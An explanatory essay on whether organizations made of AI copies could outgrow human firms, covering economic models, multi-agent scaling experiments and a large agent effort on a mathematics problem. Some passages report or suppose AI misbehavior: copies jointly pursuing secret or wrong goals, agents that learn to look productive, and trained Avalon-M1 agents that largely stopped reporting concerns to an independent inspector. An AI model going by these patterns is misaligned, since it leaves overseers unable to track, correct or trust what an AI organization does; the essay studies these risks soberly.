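The simplest argument that copies of an AI would escape these limits is that most of the trouble in large organizations comes from people wanting different things. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a human mind can do. Many industries have large economies of scale, but companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would not need to monitor its staff, and nobody in it would hide information or scheme for promotion. Dai concludes that such a company would avoid almost all internal coordination costs and could grow much larger. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of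 one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

A large part of the copies' advantage comes from giving each other honest answers. A human supervisor may accept a favor from a worker in return for keeping quiet about a mistake, but two copies with the same aim have nothing to gain from such a deal, so they can ask each other for whatever they need to know.

Dai also expects gains from mergers between monopolies in different industries, because the merged firms could supply each other at cost. Suppose one monopolist makes motors for $20 each, and another puts one motor into each machine it sells. Customers buy 100 − P machines at a price of P dollars. If the firms are separate, the supplier earns the most by charging $60 per motor, and the manufacturer then charges $80 per machine. They sell 20 machines and earn $1,200 between them. A merged firm would count the motor at its cost of $20, charge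 $60 per machine, sell 40 and earn $1,600. Human managers may lose much of this gain in disputes over internal prices, as happened when General Motors bought EDS. Copies with one aim wouldn't care which division recorded the profit.

The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of the firm. They suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth are "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. People can pass on only a little of what they know and do so slowly, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design agents that don't shirk. They also describe a model in which AI lowers the cost of keeping different skills in one firm. At some point, the economy in the model switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many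 industries.

But disloyalty doesn't cause all coordination problems. In a reply to Dai, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah recalled that when he worked in large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, rather than disagreement with it. Perfectly loyal copies would still have to explain such a plan to each other.

Dai's answer uses Hanson's idea, described earlier, of a firm imitating separate companies. If explaining the whole plan takes too much effort, the firm can run its divisions as if they were independent, and the chief executive can step in only in the rare cases where that would clearly help. Selective intervention like this fails in human firms largely because division managers can't trust the head office to stay out, and because they have reasons to mislead it. Loyal copies would remove both problems. The effort of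 communicating would then limit how often the head office intervenes, but not how large the firm can be.

This is the best argument that AI organizations could outgrow human ones. It persuaded Shah that conflicts of interest matter significantly more than the other costs, but Dai was still not certain. Hanson had written that even people with identical values may coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out what other obstacles Hanson had in mind. Dai also noted that many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting the future from theory.

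### A chief executive with time for everyone

A human chief executive who works 2,500 hours a year has 45 seconds a year for each of 200,000 employees. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines that Google, which has about that many employees, could run its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as software. Copies of this AI executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. Only the computing power Google gave them would limit their attention.

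A central version of the AI would also learn from everything its copies had seen, through summaries, shared internal data or direct changes to its own network. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central mind, because a single good strategic decision can be worth billions. This extends a finding of Qian's model, in which firms spend heavily on getting top managers' work right. A human firm can't give its chief executive a thousand more years to think about a decision, however much it pays.

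Copying also saves the time and money spent on training. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) reports that a human takes two or three decades to become productive, and that raising an American child to 18 costs more than $200,000. A digital mind needs only a computer to run on. Copying would also remove one cause of Brooks's law, the time newcomers take to learn a project, because a copy of someone on the project would already know it.

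An automated firm could copy a whole department that works well together as easily as it copies a file. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel expects automated firms to become much larger than today's firms, but not necessarily to absorb the whole economy, because a firm still needs profits and losses in an outside market to tell whether its plans are good.

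Patel gives only a 25% chance that AI firms will work roughly this way. The essay is more a list of possibilities than a forecast, and it assumes that AI can do basically any job a human can.

### When local knowledge can travel

Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge stays with the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this argument because it can turn local know-how into data that a firm can send anywhere, and because it lets a head office process far more data than human managers could.

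Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighborhood likes, and the three parties later bargain over the proceeds. Managers who own their cafés can threaten to carry on alone, so they have a strong reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, the managers can't make this threat, but headquarters can make the cafés work together.

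Two numbers describe the choice. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés jointly. The second, α, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Joint direction must add at least three times as much as the managers could get alone. Both are measured as fractions of the value of a manager's effort in one café with headquarters' help. If the managers could get a fifth of that value alone, joint direction must raise it by 60%. If they could get nothing alone, any gain from joint direction is enough.

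The number three comes from the rule for dividing the proceeds. Each party receives the average of what it would add if all three parties joined the business in random order. A manager joins before headquarters half the time, and can then only work alone. One time in six, the manager joins right after headquarters and before the other manager. In the remaining cases the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Managers therefore have more reason to work hard under central ownership if λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the condition above. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so it adds no further condition.

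If managers can't pass on their local knowledge, the model supports Hayek. A café is worthless to headquarters without the knowledge needed to run it, so the managers should own the cafés however large λ is. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, the condition applies again.

Processing capacity matters just as much. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better when λ is above 1.2, provided headquarters can process information from all of them. If it can handle only ten, λ must be above 12 for the same certainty. A human head office might never meet the threshold of 12, while an AI could easily meet the threshold of 1.2.

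This argument doesn't depend on the copies being loyal, because the managers in the model still act in their own interest. It therefore supports the claim that firms could be larger even if Dai is wrong about shared aims. But the model leaves out the lobbying and collusion that make large human firms inefficient, so it doesn't show that a firm with self-interested managers could grow without limit.

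Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

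These examples show that information technology can be used to move decisions away from local managers. They are weaker evidence about how large an organization can become, because retail chains repeat similar work in many places and many other things also helped them grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not headcount, so they didn't necessarily learn to coordinate more people.

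### Taking the causes one by one

The causes of diseconomies in human organizations don't all depend on human nature to the same degree.

| Cause | What copying changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | A firm can buy more attention by running more copies | Each copy knows only part of the work |
| Training time | A new copy has all the skills of the original | It must still learn the details of a new task |
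| Poor motivation | Copies need not get tired or bored | They may learn to look productive instead of being productive |
| Diverging interests | All copies can have the same aim | Each may favor its own task, or change with experience |
| Distortion between layers | Copies can send complete records and interpret them alike | They may also misread them alike |
| Local knowledge | A firm can record it and send it anywhere | Rare cases and very recent changes |

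Copying an AI relieves the limit on attention less than Patel suggests, at least when the copies' jobs depend on each other. Suppose each copy runs one product, and each pair of products needs one minute of coordination a week. A thousand copies have 499,500 pairs, which takes 8.3 hours of each copy's week if they share the work equally. Ten times as many copies have about a hundred times as many pairs, or 50 million, so each copy's share rises to 83 hours. As with people, the remedy is to split the work into divisions that rarely affect each other.

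Thinking faster doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that a digital mind's components could be millions of times faster than neurons. But if all the copies speed up equally, they produce more work each day and also more conflicts between pieces of work, so they spend the same share of their time on coordination. An AI organization could grow larger than a human one only if communication took less time relative to the work itself, or if the copies found better ways to divide the work.

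Copies of an AI may well lose less information than people do when they communicate. Patel expects models to exchange the internal numbers they compute with, and therefore predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". If Williamson's model is right, even a modest improvement would matter, because halving the loss at each layer raised the firm's best size in the earlier example from 39,000 workers to 8 billion.

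Copying messages exactly prevents garbling, but not the loss of detail that Williamson blamed on executives' limited attention. If 10,000 workers send complete records to the top, someone has to decide which parts matter, and any summary will leave something out. Patel concedes in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep communicating in short messages, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what is important.

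Copies may also be worse than people at catching each other's mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent tend to make the same errors, so the errors don't cancel out. In the earlier example, a majority vote among three independent messages reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the three messengers are copies that misread the order in the same cases, the error rate stays at 10%. A firm could have different models check each other, but it would then lose some of the benefits of identical workers.

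Copying an AI would more certainly save training time. A copy assigned to an unfamiliar client still has to read the client's files, but that takes much less time than raising and educating a person.

Motivation is a harder case, because an agent that doesn't get bored may still not try to do what its owner wants. Developers train agents on measures of success that are always incomplete. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing an employment contract, which can't cover every situation either. They argue that AI agents optimize something, but nobody can be sure what it is. Monitoring would become unnecessary only if developers solved this problem, and Hadfield and Koh don't assume that they will.

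Hayek's problem would shrink as firms recorded more of what happens in them, but it might not disappear. Data are scarcest for unusual cases, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in those cases for a while. They also point out that AI agents would create new situations that other agents must handle. A planner who can process a thousand times as much information is no better off if the economy becomes a thousand times as complicated. Still, they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

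### Would the copies really agree?

Dai's argument assumes that every copy is aligned with its principal, the person it works for, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. But an organization of copies can grow without this, as long as the copies agree with each other. Copies that all pursue the same wrong goal would avoid internal conflict just as well, and would be a much bigger problem for their owner than a disloyal employee. In a passage that a reader quotes in reply to Dai, Bostrom argued that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to pursue secret long-term goals, because it would have no disgruntled employees for others to bribe or hire away.

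Patel expects the conflict of interest between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know almost everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

Identical copies of an AI can still have conflicting goals. Two copies that each try to make their own project succeed will compete for the firm's computers. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. A firm that gives each copy a separate target of this kind may recreate the rivalry between human departments.

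In the budget contest described earlier, ten selfish divisions spend $900,000 on lobbying for $1 million. Suppose instead that each division values another division's success at 99% of its own. Winning then matters only 1% as much to it, and the ten divisions together spend $9,000. So if training gets copies most of the way to a common aim, most of the waste disappears. It is hard to imagine human managers coming that close.

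Copies that start with a common aim may still drift apart as they work on different things. Readers of the 2012 LessWrong post disagreed about how quickly this would happen. One imagined taking over the world with thousands of uploaded copies of himself, all with the same goals. Another replied that the copies would soon be more like identical twins, and that coordinating thousands of them would be only slightly easier than coordinating thousands of strangers. He added that people often fail to cooperate even with their own future selves, as when they put off work. Neither had evidence about actual copies. The comparison with strangers seems too pessimistic, since copies would start with the same memories and goals, but the warning against treating them as one mind is fair.

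*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) suggests that a group of AIs may pursue goals less consistently than a single AI of equal ability, because its members may have different goals that pull it in different directions. The group may also be harder to correct. When it succeeds or fails at a shared task, it is difficult to tell which member was responsible, and a member that tries out a new skill may disrupt the others' work and learn to stop trying. Human teams have long had these problems, which don't depend on greed or laziness.

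One remedy is to replace the copies before they change much. Shulman (2010) proposed this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* for emulations, detailed software models of human brains. The organization would save a well-tested mind, run many copies of it for a limited time, then delete them and start again from the saved version. Copies that cared about the group's aims would accept deletion, and any number of copies could keep the same values.

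The drawback is that the organization also deletes what the copies have learned. If a fresh copy needs two hours to read up on a project and works for ten hours in all, it spends 20% of its time reading. If it works for 100 hours, it spends 2%, but it has ten times as long to develop aims of its own. The organization could save a new version after the reading, but that version would keep any change in values that had already happened. The organization would therefore need tests for such changes, and testing a mind's values is much harder than testing its skills.

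Specialization creates a similar trade-off. If different AI systems are best at law, engineering and sales, a firm that uses the best one for each job may bring back the conflicts of interest that copies were supposed to remove. Dai thinks one AGI could instead train its copies for different jobs and probably keep their values the same. Human firms face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to hire an outside expert or train someone they already trust.

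## Do today's groups of AI agents lose efficiency as they grow?

Groups of AI agents usually lose efficiency as they grow. In most experiments, each additional agent adds less than the one before, and on some tasks a group does worse than a single agent. But the loss varies greatly with the task, and in September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

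AI models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The cost of running an agent depends mostly on how many tokens its model processes, much as the cost of an employee depends on paid hours.

### One budget, several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In the second, a coordinator directed and checked the work. In the third, the agents had no coordinator but could talk to each other. In the fourth, they had a coordinator and could also talk to each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave each the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

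Groups helped most in financial analysis, where those with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, probably because the work divides easily. One agent can study a company's debts while another studies its sales. Agents that talked to each other did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web. But in a planning game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

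Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a group could use only a fraction of what the single agent used. This is like replacing a full-time employee with four people who each work ten hours a week and also have to attend meetings. The experiment shows when it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among agents, but an AI organization would more likely grow by increasing the total amount.

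Groups also tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and coordination still used tokens. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the new cases the researchers tested.

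### The cost of listening to everyone

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) let total token use rise with the number of agents. One to eight copies of a model, each with an invented personality, discussed exam questions for three rounds. Before writing a message, each agent read everything the others had written so far. A group of n agents writes 3n messages, so its members read earlier messages 3n(3n − 1)/2 times in total, which is 15 times for two agents, 66 for four and 276 for eight. Token use therefore grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

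Adding agents raised accuracy at first and then lowered it when the models were large, but only made results worse when the models were small.

Larger groups also have longer conversations, and models can lose track of long texts. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues padded the conversations with filler so that all were equally long. One model still got 61% of abstract algebra questions right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each group answered only 17 questions, three times each, so it got 31, 37 and 33 answers right out of 51, and the fall from four agents to eight could easily be chance. Another model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. That is a drop of 14 correct answers out of 51, which is harder to attribute to chance.

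Costs can grow more slowly than the square of the number of agents. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) had each agent pass on only a short summary of its work, and costs rose roughly in proportion to the complexity of the group. They gave technical computer tasks to groups of one, three, five and seven agents. Groups of five did best, and groups of seven did worse, partly because they ran out of time. The larger groups also had new roles, such as a tester or a planner, so we can't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of dividing the work differently.

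Sander and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that only fairly capable models benefit from working in groups, while Kim and colleagues found that groups stop helping once a single agent is good enough. Both findings can be true, because a weak model may not be able to use information from other agents and a strong one may not need it. If so, stronger models will benefit from teamwork mainly on tasks that, unlike exam questions, are too long or too hard for one agent.

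### When copies make the same mistakes

Agents that work on the same question are useful only if they bring something different to it. A standard formula from statistics shows how much similarity matters. Suppose n agents each estimate a number, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

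The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent agents the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents are worth about five, and so are a million, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

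Voting has a similar limit. Suppose that each copy of a model gets 10% of questions wrong, with all copies making the same mistake on about 2% of questions and each copy erring independently on 8% of the rest. The correlation between two copies' errors is then 0.2. A vote among very many copies removes the independent errors but still gets about 2% of the questions wrong.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how similar agents' answers are. The title refers to the rope-pulling experiments described earlier, though these agents repeat each other rather than make less effort. Up to 30 copies of a small model answered questions separately and then debated them for two rounds. Judging by how often they agreed, the debating agents were worth at most about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and about 1.8 on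 mathematical word problems. On one of the multiple-choice sets, the correlation between copies was already 0.97 before the debate began.

On the word problems, debate itself made the agents more alike. Thirty agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's were worth about six independent ones. Debate improved accuracy, but mostly by making agents reconsider their answers. Agents that saw only their own earlier answers came within three percentage points of those that debated. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling.

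These numbers overstate the waste. Agents that all give the right answer agree perfectly, and more variety wouldn't improve their answers. The models were also small and are now well out of date. Most importantly, the formula applies to agents that do the same task. Ten copies that each write a different part of a program aren't redundant, even if they are very similar. Correlation limits how well copies can check each other's work much more than it limits how much work they can divide among themselves.

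Even so, checking reduces errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. They multiplied 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. So a model can catch some of the mistakes it makes in another role, perhaps because finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one.

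### Brooks's law in tokens

In software, agents can divide the work instead of all answering the same question. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use *per agent* fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. They conclude that about eight is the most efficient size.

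That conclusion doesn't follow, because the customer pays for the application, not for each agent, and total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents. Suppose one agent needs a million tokens to build a shop, and eight agents need 400,000 each. The eight use fewer tokens per agent, but 3.2 million in total. The larger group is less efficient unless it builds a better shop or finishes sooner, and this part of the study measured neither quality nor speed.

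It therefore provides little evidence about Brooks's law, which is about projects finishing late. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialized roles. Compared with agents organized in other ways, this team produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

### Training copies to work as a company

These experiments all used models that had not been specially trained for the groups they worked in. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did train a model for its group. The model plays every role in a small company, where a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. The copies differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any other's work.

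The training used trial and error on 147 kinds of task, including writing software, mathematics and managing investments. After each attempt, every copy in the company received the same credit for the company's result, whatever its own contribution. This removes the incentive people have to loaf when they split a reward. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to about five, so that working in parallel would be worthwhile.

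Training changed how the companies organized themselves. At first, the chief executive managed every specialist directly. Later, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of all hires on software projects. The lead engineer became the hub of the team, as Bolton and Dewatripont's theory of communication in firms predicts. Specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the chief executive mostly looked at the lead's work.

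But the leads did most of the building themselves, unlike the middle managers in Radner's theory, who exist to summarize what their subordinates know. The leads spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The result resembles Brooks's surgical team. Plans that split the code into parts for different agents fell from 71% to 36% of the total, while plans in which one agent built and others tested and reviewed rose from 22% to 49%.

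Zarov and colleagues had told the model to have a chief executive and penalized it for hiring fewer specialists than it was allowed, so they partly determined the company's structure. The model may also have learned about lead engineers from human writing, but nobody told it to hire any, and the share rose as training rewarded the teams that did well.

### A tree or a mesh?

In long projects, coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. Zarov and colleagues compared these figures with two simple models in which each link between two agents takes a share c of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. In a reporting tree, the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n.

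The difference hardly matters in a small team, but it determines whether a large one is possible. With the best-fitting value of c for each model, a full mesh of 20 agents would spend 91% of its time on coordination, and a mesh of 22 would have no time left to work. In a tree, the share would never exceed about 32%, even with 10,000 agents.

The tree fits the measurements well, whereas the mesh is a poor fit. But there are reasons to doubt that coordination levels off at 32%. Among projects that had teams of both sizes, coordination's share rose by 7.2 percentage points between four specialists and eight. The tree predicts a rise of about 3 points and the mesh about 19, so the actual growth seems to fall between the two predictions, closer to the tree's. Specialists in larger teams also coordinated more with each other instead of through the chief executive. The comparison also depends on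 counting the use of shared documents as coordination, as Zarov and colleagues acknowledge.

Agents also read each other's work records much more often in larger teams. The number of pairs that exchanged private messages grew only in proportion to the number of specialists, but the total number of reads grew as the number of specialists to the power of 1.87. At that rate, in a team with ten times as many specialists, each would read about seven times as many records, which no team could sustain for long as it grew.

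### What the extra agents bought

The amount of code teams wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. Doubling the specialists therefore produced about 33% more code, or 34% less per specialist. On open-ended tasks, which allow many different approaches, the exponent was 0.66, so doubling produced 58% more. The exponent was only 0.31 on tasks with a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing program in another language, where a team has nothing left to write once the program is finished.

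The exponents make the losses look larger than they are, because N leaves out the chief executive. Going from one specialist to eight takes the whole team from two agents to nine, a factor of only 4.5. If code grew exactly in proportion to the whole team, the exponent would be about 0.73 rather than 1. On open-ended tasks, eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much code as one, not far short of 4.5. But lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a good programmer often solves a problem with fewer.

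Test scores are more informative. Zarov and colleagues compared teams with two other ways to use more computing. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as a team with eight specialists. In the second, eight agents tried the task separately, and another copy picked the best answer. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Task | One agent | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists | One agent, same tokens as 8 | 8 separate tries |
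|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Web searches | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Fixing software | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

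Scores rose steadily with team size only in professional work and research reports, which are easy to divide. Two or four specialists did best on proofs, and larger teams were no help at all with command-line tasks. (The software test had only 51 tasks, so its ups and downs may be chance.)

Across the tests where the team beat a single agent, the single agent closed about four fifths of the gap when it could write as many tokens as the team. Most of the team's advantage therefore came from writing more tokens, and only a little from working together. Averaged over all the tests, the eight separate attempts scored less than a point below the team.

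The main advantage of a team was speed. A single agent with the same number of tokens took about three times as long (for example, 132 minutes per proof instead of 48). The separate attempts took almost twice as long as the team, since someone had to wait for the slowest of the eight and then read them all. These times are calculated from standard reading and writing speeds, so they don't depend on how busy the computers were. Working about three times as fast with the same number of tokens would matter to a firm in a hurry, and it contrasts with the usual view that adding people to a late project doesn't speed it up.

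Working faster can improve a team's results when time is limited. Zarov and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model with fixed research times. The team did worse than a single agent when both had three minutes, because it was still planning and hiring, but did better when they had five minutes or more. In projects that ran for up to 12 hours, however, teams with two or four specialists finished only about one point ahead of a single agent, and the team with eight finished slightly behind it.

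### Copies that stop contributing

Dai argued that copies of one AI would avoid most coordination costs because they would share an aim. Zarov and colleagues tested how copies of their model behave when each has its own payoff. In a *public-goods game*, each player receives play-money tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Everyone benefits from the pot, so the group does best if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens.

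Halfway through training, copies contributed 81% of their tokens. Fifty training steps later, they contributed 31%, and from then on nobody contributed in the last round of most games. Contributions later recovered to about 50%, roughly their early level. When players could punish each other, they contributed at least 94% throughout training.

Another game suggests that the copies were cautious rather than greedy. Each of eight players could take a small certain reward or join a hunt that gave a larger reward, but only if at least six joined. The copies chose the hunt 98% of the time early in training, but only 56% of the time by the end. They increasingly explained that the others might not join, but they didn't talk more about their own interests. This is odd because the players had identical networks, so each could have reasoned that the others would probably think as it did.

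Dai's argument is about copies that want the same thing, so these games don't refute it. They show that copying a mind doesn't give the copies a shared aim when the rules reward them separately. In their actual work, where they all shared one reward, the copies became more helpful. The proportion of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. At every stage of training, copies also managed a shared fishery without exhausting it.

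Good teamwork among the copies didn't make them better at keeping their human overseers informed. In one test, agents had the chance to take control away from a human committee. None did, but they largely stopped reporting their concerns to an independent inspector. At least one agent reported concerns in every game early in training, but in at most 7% of games from the halfway point on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this. An owner could therefore lose track of what an AI organization is doing even while its members cooperate well.

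### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. There was a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, a point where the solution breaks down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort had begun a week earlier, used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

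Zarov and colleagues summarize how OpenAI organized the agents, drawing on the company's announcement and an interview with its researcher Noam Brown. OpenAI formed several groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems, and carried insights between groups.

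Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", OpenAI's Dan Roberts said in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. People did what the head office and the links between divisions do in a firm.

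The group of 10,000 agents accomplished something extraordinary, so coordination problems didn't cripple it. Most of the roughly 50 million pairs of agents must have ignored each other. But the result doesn't show how efficient the group was, because OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, and nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent running for a hundred years, and a single agent that needed only a tenth as much computing would still have taken ten years, too slow to be useful.

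Looking for a proof also suits large groups unusually well, because only one attempt has to succeed, and failed attempts do no harm as long as someone can recognize the successful one. Suppose each agent independently has one chance in 5,000 of finding the key idea. With 10,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds it. The additional agents would add nothing if they were copies that all tried the same idea, which is a good reason to give different groups different versions of the problem. A company whose 10,000 agents had to produce parts of one working product would not get this benefit, because a failure in any part could ruin the product.

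### From nine agents to ten thousand

Most of the careful measurements come from groups of fewer than 35 agents, so they are very weak evidence about groups of thousands. If Avalon-M1's exponents held at any size, 10,000 specialists would write about 44 times as much code as one specialist at an exponent of 0.41, and about 440 times as much at 0.66. That is a tenfold difference, compared with less than twofold for eight specialists. The measurements also can't show whether one exponent would apply at every size, since a team of 10,000, unlike a team of nine, would have to split into divisions.

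Small experiments are better at showing which mechanisms are involved. Copies make the same mistakes, exchanging messages takes time away from work, and adding agents doesn't help with tasks that can't be divided. None of these problems depends on human nature, and all of them should matter in larger groups too.

Zarov and colleagues report that Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 copies of its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but the gains shrank. On one kind of mathematical task, a team of 100 formed two tiers without being told to, with about a dozen agents leading smaller groups. On a different task, copies of the same model stayed in one flat group. A sufficiently capable model therefore doesn't need special training to build a hierarchy, and it seems to build one only for some kinds of work.

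Training can still change how much a model gains from working in a team. On 16 tests, the trained Avalon model scored an average of 3.6 points higher with eight specialists than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which other developers built from the same base model without this training, scored 2.7 points lower with specialists than alone. Part of the gap may reflect Nemotron's unfamiliarity with the tools rather than poor teamwork. Zarov and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train a comparable model only for solo work, so they can't say how much of their model's overall improvement came from learning to work in a team.

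They are unsure whether their method would work for hundreds of agents, because in a larger group it is harder to tell from a shared result what each agent did well. The agents in a large AI organization might therefore have more trouble learning to work together, even if none of them ever slack off.

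## Which limits would bind even a superintelligence?

Some limits on organizations would remain even if every member were loyal, tireless and brilliant. A few come from physics or the structure of the work, and another comes from the people who want to stay in charge.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Suppose a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and N workers divide the rest equally. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N of the time that one worker would need, so the speed-up is

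1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much extra processors would speed up a computation. If 5% of the work is serial, a thousand workers need 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 of the original time, which makes them 19.6 times as fast as one worker. Even a million workers would be less than 20 times as fast as one.

| Workers | Speed-up if 20% is serial | If 5% is serial | If 1% is serial |
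|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

These figures are optimistic in assuming that communication takes no time, but they apply only to a single job. If the thousand workers split into 50 teams of 20, with one such job each, each team works 10.3 times as fast as one person, and together they do about 513 times as much work as one person. Serial steps therefore limit how fast an organization can finish one job much more than how much total work it can do. They matter most in a race or an emergency, and in research where each question depends on the answer to the previous one.

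Faster minds also shorten the serial part. If each of the thousand workers thinks ten times as fast, they finish the job 196 times as fast as one ordinary worker. But faster thinking speeds up only the steps that consist of thinking. If waiting for something physical takes up 1% of the original time, the job can never go more than 100 times as fast, no matter how many workers there are or how fast they think.

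### Can research be divided without limit?

Many forecasts of very fast progress rely on a model named after the economist Chad Jones, in which technology advances faster as more researchers work on it. The gain may be less than proportional, but the model sets no upper limit on how fast progress can be. For example, if the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

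In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that adding people can't speed up a project without limit. More engineers will improve an assembly line faster, but there is a ceiling on the progress they can make in five minutes, however many there are. Trammell attributes this ceiling to the slow exchange of information between human brains. It is hard to divide a big project among people who only faintly understand how their own part fits in.

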